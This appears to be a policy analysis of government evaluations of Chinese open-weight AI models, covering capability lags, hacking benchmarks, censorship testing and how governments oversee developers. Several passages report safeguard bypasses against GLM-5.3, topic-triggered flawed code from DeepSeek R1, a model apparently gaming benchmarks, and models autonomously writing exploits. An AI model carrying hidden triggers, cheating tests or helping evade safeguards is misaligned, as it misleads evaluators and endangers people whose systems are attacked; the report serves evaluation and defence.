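NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to about 11 times the earlier level. The increase is partly due to the starting point, since DeepSeek released R1 in late January.

Download figures are also a rough guide to use, because an automated system can download the same file thousands of times and a company that downloads it once can serve a million people. Lambert and Brand, who keep their own count, got very different numbers from CAISI's. The totals depend on which models one includes and on whether one removes the days when some models recorded more than ten million downloads, far above their normal level. CAISI's count put OpenAI first among developers because it included GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

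Counts of actual requests are better evidence of demand, and they were also high. Ticong wrote that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model that CAISI used for comparison received in its first month.

### Lutnick's conclusions and CAISI's evidence

Commerce Secretary Lutnick drew broader conclusions in the announcement than the results supported. He said "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that the findings showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek was far behind in hacking, but V3.1 was close to the best American models in general knowledge and ahead of the American open-weight model on most tests. CAISI had tested only one foreign developer, so its results are no reason to distrust models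 from other foreign developers, including Chinese ones.

Hartford called the evaluation a "political hit piece". He has some grounds for suspicion, because CAISI was assessing a competitor of American companies for a department whose job includes promoting American business. But a sponsor's bias does not make a measurement wrong, and these measurements are unusually easy to check. DeepSeek's weights and many of the benchmarks are public, so critics could rerun the tests. Lambert and Brand compared CAISI's scores with DeepSeek's own and found only one score with a serious discrepancy.

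Outsiders cannot check the private benchmarks in the same way. CAISI had a good reason to keep the questions from developers, who might otherwise train on them. It could have partly answered the objection by letting an independent university repeat the private tests.

CAISI reported no backdoor or hidden surveillance in the weights, as Hartford correctly noted, though Lutnick's talk of danger may also have led some readers to think it had caught DeepSeek spying. Hartford suggested that readers run the model and watch their network traffic. This would show whether the software around the model was sending data out, but not whether the model had been trained to behave differently when a prompt contained a particular word or subject. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious flaws more often when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet, possibly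 as an accidental result of its training. CAISI's headline benchmark findings did not cover this kind of behavior, so the senators' question about backdoors remained largely open.

### Who acted on the findings

CAISI could publish its results but could not make anyone act on them. DeepSeek could have strengthened its next models, businesses could have switched to other models or added protections, and officials could have restricted DeepSeek's products.

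Many officials had decided against DeepSeek before CAISI published its report. The US Navy and several states had banned it by March 2025, when the Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025) came out. In February, Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican from Illinois, had proposed banning it from government devices. He told Axios he hoped CAISI's report would win more support from both parties. The defence bill that became law in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. CAISI's findings may have helped, but lawmakers had been working on such bans for months before the report.

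The evaluation's effect on businesses is harder to determine. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd, one of the seven who had written to Lutnick, praised the evaluation for helping researchers, developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms, but he gave no example of anyone who had done so (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). A company might also have responded to the findings by keeping the model and adding stronger controls, which would not show up in download figures.

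The findings do not seem to have quickly changed how DeepSeek released its models. The company released V3.2 at the start of December 2025, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that it did not appear to have done any safety testing beforehand. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy does require tests before it publishes weights, but the policy came 14 months after CAISI's evaluation and has no clear link to it.

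In July 2026 CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant to hijacking than the other open-weight models it had tested. CAISI's security and safeguard tests had included DeepSeek V4, so DeepSeek had apparently not caught up with Z.ai on security by then. V4 may still have been more secure than R1-0528, but CAISI did not use the same test on both, so their scores cannot be used to measure any improvement.

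If DeepSeek had participated, CAISI could have sent it the hijacking results before launch, and the company could have trained the model further before anyone relied on it. But people had already downloaded the three models many times, and improvements to later models would not reach those copies.

### The missing censorship results

CAISI repeated its censorship test in November 2025 on Kimi K2 Thinking, using a larger set of questions and adding Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, the model followed about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, similar to R1-0528 on the new set. It followed 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. These percentages can't be compared with September's because the questions changed.

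After that, CAISI stopped publishing these results. In August 2026, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) released a letter to Lutnick from Representative Ro Khanna of California, the committee's senior Democrat. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the Action Plan had told it to study them. He asked whether CAISI would test future models for propaganda and censorship, and requested an answer by 1 September.

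CAISI's reports up to the date of his letter bear him out.

| Model | Published | Security or safeguard results | Censorship results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Yes | No |

Khanna linked the omission to wider trouble at CAISI, including the reported order to stop publishing its model reviews. That order cannot explain the first gap, in the V4 Pro evaluation, which left out both security and censorship results. CAISI published that evaluation on 1 May, more than a month before the Wall Street Journal reported the order. By July it was publishing on security again but not on censorship, which looks more like a choice about subject matter. The joint report on Kimi K3 is a weaker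 example because it was a preliminary study of hacking, and there was little reason to cover politics in it.

Despite the omission, CAISI may have kept running the tests and sharing the results inside the government, and the phrase "as appropriate" in the Action Plan let it decide what to publish. But the public lost the only official series of results on the subject after two reports, just as Chinese models were becoming more capable. Anyone choosing V4 Pro in May 2026 could learn from CAISI how well it solved mathematics problems and what it cost per task, but not whether it was more or less censored than R1-0528.

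## How far Chinese open-weight models trail US models

Official estimates from 2026 put the leading Chinese open-weight models roughly four to eight months behind the leading American models, which are closed. The figure depends on which abilities the testers measured and who chose the tests. In August 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched the skill at writing attack code that an American model had reached about four months earlier, but it was probably further behind at long attacks on whole networks. CAISI has assessed five Chinese models since its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, one of them jointly with UK AISI.

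### How a lag in months is computed

To compare models released at different times, CAISI first needs a single score for each. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. From a large set of exam results, the method estimates both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

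p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model solves the task half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

CAISI measures ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored that model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time.

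To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and picks out the models that beat every earlier one from the same country, starting with OpenAI's o1. It then fits a straight line through the American ones. A Chinese model's lag is the time between when that line reached its score and when the model came out. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

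Random error in the score barely affects this result. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American score rose by 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro was 28 points, or about half a month of progress at that rate. The choice of benchmarks can matter much more, because the formula gives each model a single ability score for all tasks. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many hacking exercises.

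The lag also holds only on the day a Chinese model is released. If US models keep improving and no Chinese developer releases a better model for three months, a lag of eight months grows to eleven.

### General ability

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but CAISI found it only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of the tasks in CVE-Bench, which involves exploiting known software flaws, compared with V3.1's 36.7%. Both models solved 40.0% of the hacking exercises in Cybench. Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics competitions, but in hacking and software engineering it trailed Anthropic's Opus 4, released more than five months earlier. CAISI did not estimate a time lag from these results.

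It did so for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, after running the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings. The table shows the percentage of tasks that V4 Pro and two American models solved.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
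| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 |

V4 Pro was close to the American models in science and mathematics but far behind in hacking, abstract puzzles and PortBench. The mathematics tests no longer distinguish these models well because all three solve nearly every problem.

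Two months later, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so it was about six months behind. The detailed scores in CAISI's full report give reason to doubt that this is a clear improvement on V4 Pro's eight months. On the seven benchmarks outside hacking for which the report lists both models, they scored within about two percentage points of each other, and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on two. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to an American model from August 2025, about four months older than GPT-5.2.

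A change in the tests may explain part of this. V4 Pro did badly at abstract reasoning, which counted for a fifth of its overall score but was not covered by the 15 benchmarks behind GLM-5.2's score. CAISI also used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for the mathematics tests, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The two-month difference is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers were catching up in general.

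### Hacking

On hacking alone, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, so the lag is about four months. UK AISI got a similar result with its own tests.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used two kinds of test, one of which was a set of 70 short tasks. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

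The other test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company's network. The model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. UK AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore understates V4 Pro's lag. The institute treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

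UK AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their main benchmark was ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of milestones the model reaches, from triggering the faulty code to making the program run any code the attacker chooses.

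Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not reach the last milestone, a full exploit, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so on 20 on average. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5.

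Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models had completed it in six or seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

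GLM-5.3 brought a much larger change less than a month after Kimi K3's launch. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model on 17 September. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer Z.ai, compared it with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April, and found that both can build complete exploits without human help. They also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts.

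Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October that shows how test settings can distort a model's score. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that the model at first scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute's staff found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that affected how the software handled the model's reasoning and ran both Chinese models again. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had scored 5.22, but the institute seems not to have rerun it with the new settings.

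Several testers have run ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, with roughly similar results. The Japanese institute measured 52% of the maximum score, Z.ai 54% and CAISI about 61%, but CAISI counted the best of three tries at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed one. Mythos Preview had scored 57% in CAISI's July report. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but GLM-5.3 seems to have come close to Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced that model. Mythos 5, only two months older than GLM-5.3, was still far ahead at 78% in Z.ai's figures.

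GLM-5.3 did less well in longer attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios in which it had to plan an attack, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from failures. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 could therefore be as much as eight months behind at this kind of work. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

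### From release to published result

CAISI took about a month to publish most of these assessments. Moonshot and Z.ai offered Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on their own servers before releasing the weights, so the table counts from the day the public could first use each model.

| Model | First public use | Published result | Days | Timing relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | 36 days after |
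| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 at most | 30 days after at most |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | 31 days after |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | 4 days before the planned release |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 | About 20 days after |

The result for Kimi K3 came out so quickly partly because it was preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run, so they published only hacking results, based on a small set of benchmarks. GLM-5.2 received a much fuller assessment, including tests of general ability, hijacking and safeguards. CAISI completed that work in 22 days and published it nine days later.

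The Japanese institute's results show how quickly a finding can go out of date. On 2 October, the institute reported, based on a test of GLM-5.2, that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about a month. Four weeks later, the institute published its test of GLM-5.3, which reached the most advanced level on eight tasks. GLM-5.2 had not reached that level on any.

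### Why the estimates differ

Estimates for the same model can differ by six months, as they do for V4 Pro.

| Model | Tester | What the tests covered | Closest American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Benchmarks DeepSeek selected | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
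| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated networks | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

DeepSeek had an obvious reason to report benchmarks on which V4 Pro did well. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes its estimate more trustworthy. It also used two non-public tests, whose answers were less likely to be in a model's training data. V4 Pro was 16 or 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on both of these, but ahead of it on four of the public tests.

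Memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the hacking exercises in CTF-Archive are public and V4 Pro still trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on them. The tests on which it did badly mostly involve unfamiliar puzzles or long tasks, so it may be weaker at those. DeepSeek's estimate of two months could be fair for science and mathematics questions but misleading for an agent that has to work alone for hours.

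Private tests have a drawback too. CAISI ran the Chinese models itself but tested the American models through APIs, so it sent its private questions outside the agency only when testing American models. If a developer kept those questions and trained on them, its models would have an unfair advantage, but there is no evidence that any developer did.

Token budgets can also change the result. CAISI limits how many tokens a model can use on a task, and tokens the model writes count for more than those it reads. Applying the same limit to every model puts those that write a lot at a disadvantage. GLM-5.3 produced 170 million tokens in the tests behind one independent index, compared with a median of 72 million for similar models, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*.

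A token limit also doesn't account for differences in price. One full attempt at UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt. The extra attempts would help only with steps that V4 Pro sometimes completes. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly.

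CAISI tested American models with their external safeguards turned off. This was the right way to measure how far ahead American developers are, but it is less useful for comparing what criminals can get. Filters block ordinary Anthropic and OpenAI customers from much exploit-writing work, whereas GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the exploit-writing tasks CAISI gave it. A criminal who can't get around the filters may already find an open-weight model more useful, despite its lag of several months.

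Kimi K3's overall hacking score is the least certain because it comes from ExploitBench alone, so CAISI and UK AISI gave it a wider margin of error. That margin covers only the uncertainty from having 41 tasks. It doesn't account for the possibility that a model that is poor at attacking one part of a browser is better at other kinds of hacking, such as breaking codes.

Some tests by private companies found almost no lag in hacking. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in source code and confirming them, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding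 gains accelerate*. The lag thus seems to vary by task, with Chinese models level with American ones at finding flaws, some months behind at exploiting them, and further behind at attacking a whole network.

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* concluded that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead" of their global counterparts. That claim is easier to defend if the counterparts are other open-weight models, but CAISI's results contradict it for the best closed American models.

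### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. UK AISI's estimate is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI has not published the 2025 tests, so outsiders cannot check the earlier figure.

In July it was unclear whether this lag would last. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which arrived in April 2026, had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since UK AISI began testing, and UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would follow. Kimi K3's poor results on ExploitBench suggested that they might not for some time. GLM-5.3 then largely closed the gap with Mythos Preview, so on this one benchmark the lag seems to have stayed at about four months even though the American models had improved unusually fast.

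There is no comparable evidence for general ability. CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but the tests also changed, and CAISI has published no newer overall estimate for a Chinese model. American developers have also released stronger models since GLM-5.3, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol in September.

NIST's list of CAISI's work does not yet include an assessment of Amazon's Ergo or Mistral's Large 4, and the most recent model on it is GLM-5.3. Even if Ergo or Large 4 turned out to be better than GLM-5.3, that would shorten the lag for open-weight models as a whole but not for Chinese ones.

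### Distillation

Chinese developers may have kept up partly by distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and tasks and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is cheaper than working out from scratch how to get good answers. American developers generally forbid customers to use their models this way.

Researchers at Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder. Moonshot would have had little time to do this, because the June export controls had limited public access to Fable 5 to less than three weeks in total before Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. It is still possible, since distillation can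 come late in training and need not take long.

The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on ExploitBench. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone collecting Claude's answers would get plenty of ordinary programming but very few exploits. This would fit Kimi K3's results, but so would the simpler explanation that Moonshot did not train the model much on writing exploits. Distillation is also a poor explanation for GLM-5.2's results. Researchers suspected distillation there too, yet CAISI found the model closer to the American models in hacking than overall.

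A developer that relied entirely on distillation could not start until the American model was available, so it would always be behind. It would also have trouble copying a model that few people could use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so Z.ai had little opportunity to collect its exploits, but GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Z.ai may have distilled general programming skill from other models, but it probably developed much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability itself.

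### Further training of the same model

Developers usually train a model in two stages. They first train a base model on an enormous amount of text and code, which is expensive and can take months. In the second stage, post-training, they train it on particular kinds of work, for example by rewarding successful attempts at programming tasks. They can repeat post-training without training a new base model.

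Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base. KrASIA reported that the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the two models came out only 59 days apart. The Japanese institute independently found a similar rise, from 21% to 52%.

Some of the improvement could come from memorization. ExploitBench uses known flaws, and GLM-5.3 may have been trained on descriptions of them, or even on working exploits. Irregular found signs of memorization in a separate test where the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Memorized code played a part in about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined. But GLM-5.3 wrote exploits that ran in the Japanese test, and a memorized method would be just as useful as a new one to a criminal with an unpatched target.

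Post-training is fast, so a measured lag stays reliable for only a limited time. In July, CAISI correctly found that GLM-5.2 was "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models, but Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 only four weeks after the finding appeared on NIST's site.

The new model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Other people can also continue the training because the weights are public. CAISI tests the version the developer released, but a well-equipped group could make its own copy better at hacking without telling anyone.

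## What a government can do when it sees only cooperative firms

A government that tests only cooperative developers has little influence over anyone else's models, but it can often predict what the others will soon release. In 2026, developers with testing agreements built the models that were best at hacking, and open-weight models matched some of those abilities a few months later. This advance warning is useful if defenders have time to act on it, but it helps much less against dangers that depend on the least careful developer.

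### Three control loops

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson writes that controlling a process requires a goal, a way of acting on the process, a model of it, and a way of observing its current state. For a thermostat, these are a target temperature, a switch for the heater, a simple rule about how heating changes the room, and a thermometer.

With every developer, a government aims to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, but the kind of developer determines what the government can observe and do.

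| Group | What the government can observe, and when | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Submitted models, before release and often with safeguards reduced | Suggest fixes or a delay, and warn defenders before launch |
| Closed non-participants | The finished product from release day, and whatever the developer publishes about it | Ask for stronger filters or, for an American model, impose export controls; warn defenders |
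| Open-weight non-participants | The model itself from the day the weights appear, or a hosted version if that comes first | Warn defenders, and stop its own agencies from using the model |

Testers who can study a model closely do not always have the power to act on what they find. They can study GLM-5.3 far more closely than Meta's Muse Wonder, but only Muse Wonder's filters could still be tightened for every user, if officials persuaded Meta to do it. When a developer participates, testers can study its model closely and the developer can still fix it, but only if it agrees to. Transformer pointed out that neither the developers nor other parts of the federal government have any legal duty to listen to CAISI.

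A developer outside the programme may still have good controls of its own. Leveson would rather have company managers take responsibility for safety, because they control the product directly, and have the government step in when managers can't or won't. Meta's tests of Muse Spark were this kind of control. Without an agreement, the government cannot check before launch whether such controls work.

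Leveson also discusses what to do when feedback arrives too late. The controller then has to predict what is coming and act in advance, which engineers call feedforward. For example, a building manager might turn on the heating before a forecast cold night. A government that first sees an open-weight model on release day cannot influence the release. But if it has already tested a similar model from a participating firm, it can use those results as its forecast and start protecting the likely targets, such as hospital networks and widely used software.

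### Detectability

Control engineers have a precise test for whether a blind spot is tolerable. A system is observable if engineers can work out everything happening inside it from its measurements. Often they can't, so they ask whether the system is detectable, meaning that every part they cannot observe is stable and disturbances there die away without help. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010) explains that engineers may be unaware of some activity and unable to influence it, but they know it is "at least stable".

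Engineers usually keep a running estimate of the quantities they can't measure and correct it when a measurement differs from their prediction. If a hidden part never affects the measurements, they have nothing to correct it with. The error in their estimate then changes only as the hidden part itself does:

e(t + 1) = a × e(t)

Here e is the error and a is the number it is multiplied by each period. Suppose a government's estimate of an untested developer's ability is wrong by 40 points. If a is 0.5 per quarter, the error falls to 20, then 10, then 5. If a is 1.5, it grows to 60, then 90, then 135. According to another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, no method of correction can change a for an unobservable part of a system, so the estimate is reliable only if the system is detectable, meaning that errors in its unobservable parts shrink on their own.

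The idea applies to AI developers by analogy, although they do not follow linear equations. A government can tolerate not seeing a developer's models if that developer's progress stays close to that of the developers the government tests, or if the models become visible elsewhere soon enough for the government to respond.

The evidence from 2026 is fairly encouraging for open-weight models. Their lag behind the frontier in hacking has stayed within a range of months, partly because developers read the same research and some probably train on one another's outputs. Even the sudden improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 only brought Z.ai roughly to where Anthropic had been four months earlier. Governments can also obtain the weights, because the developers publish them.

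A model that a company uses only internally is a harder case. If a non-participant used such a model to speed up its research, outsiders might not learn of it until the company released something much stronger than they expected. Participants can also keep models to themselves, so an agreement does not fully solve this problem.

The matching condition for action in the MIT notes is that the controller must be able to influence every part of the system that would otherwise grow. The government can't meet this condition for copies of an open-weight model, because people can share and retrain them without permission. It has to protect what those copies might attack instead.

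### Warning time

In 2026, tests of a participant's model predicted what open-weight models would later do. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten. Anyone who had treated the Mythos result as a forecast would have had about three months to prepare.

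UK AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. Not all of it is spare, because testers need time to find the ability and defenders need time to respond:

spare warning time = lag + early access − testing time − time defenders need

The lag is the time from the participant's release to the release of a comparable model by a developer whose models the government does not test. Early access is how long before release the participant gives the government its model.

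The example below uses 30 days of early access, the most the June executive order provides for, and 22 days of testing, the time CAISI took to test GLM-5.2. It assumes defenders take 87 days to patch flaws. That is the median time organisations take to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to a Moody's report covered in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

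The lags of eight and four months are the ends of the range in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on outside data. A lag of zero is realistic for some abilities, since GLM-5.3 matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws in source code, by Z.ai's own figures.

| Lag | Warning time after testing | Spare warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (243 days) | 251 days | 164 days |
| 4 months (122 days) | 130 days | 43 days |
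| None | 8 days | 79 days too few |

On these figures, defenders run out of time once the lag drops below 79 days, or about two and a half months.

Early access matters more when the lag is shorter. If the lag is eight months, a government that waits for the public release still has 134 spare days. If the lag is four months, waiting leaves 13 spare days instead of 43. Early access adds to the warning only if the participant keeps to its planned launch date. If the participant postpones the launch by 30 days to make room for the test, the lag shrinks by the same 30 days and the government gains no extra warning. The postponement could still be worthwhile, because it keeps the model from the public while testers look for problems.

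The figure for defenders is probably too optimistic. Half of the flaws in the Moody's figure took longer than 87 days to patch, and organisations have strong reason to hurry when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. A general warning that AI is getting better at hacking gives them much less information to act on. If they need 180 days, they would have 71 days to spare with an eight-month lag but would be 50 days short with a four-month lag.

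The calculation also assumes that the participant's own safeguards hold. If criminals get round them on launch day, they don't have to wait for an open-weight model, so the lag gives defenders no extra time. If a developer outside the programme reaches the ability first, the government has no earlier test to learn from. Meta's statement in October that Muse Wonder had matched ChatGPT and Claude suggests this could happen.

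### How defenders used early notice

The best-documented case of defenders using advance notice is Project Glasswing. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and in April 2026 gave it to about 50 organisations so they could fix their software first. The company added about 150 more in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Mosk compared 13 large American firms that had access to the model with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic does not allow to use its models. He counted how many flaws in each firm's products became public each month. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 per firm per month, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure, which was 1.4% before the launch,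 fell by 0.9 percentage points.

The share could have fallen without any drop in attacks. If attackers exploit two flaws, the share is 2% when a firm discloses 100 and 1% when it discloses 200, but victims are no better off. There was a real worry that the extra disclosures would help attackers. Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws stayed the same, so the disclosures gave attackers no measurable help, but the study does not show that anyone suffered fewer break-ins. A steady number could still be a success if attackers would otherwise have found more flaws to exploit.

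Mosk also notes that he could see when a firm issued a fix but not when its customers installed it. Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, although he found no sign that those rules changed around the launch.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a much harsher verdict from Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By November, Anthropic was reporting nearly 38,000 possible flaws found through Glasswing, but its public ledger listed only 7,349. After Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 remained, of which 217, or about 4%, were marked as fixed.

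The two results conflict less than they appear to. The ledger seems to cover mainly open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, whereas Mosk studied large firms with security teams. The ledger's 217 fixes also clearly leave out much of what companies did with their own code. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview.

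Checking and fixing flaws now takes those volunteers longer than finding them. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities. A government that passes on many unchecked warnings could therefore increase the time defenders need.

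Even well-prepared defenders remained vulnerable. Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues had GLM-5.3 attack recent versions of Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (2026). The model worked out the flaws from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took no more than two days. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome.

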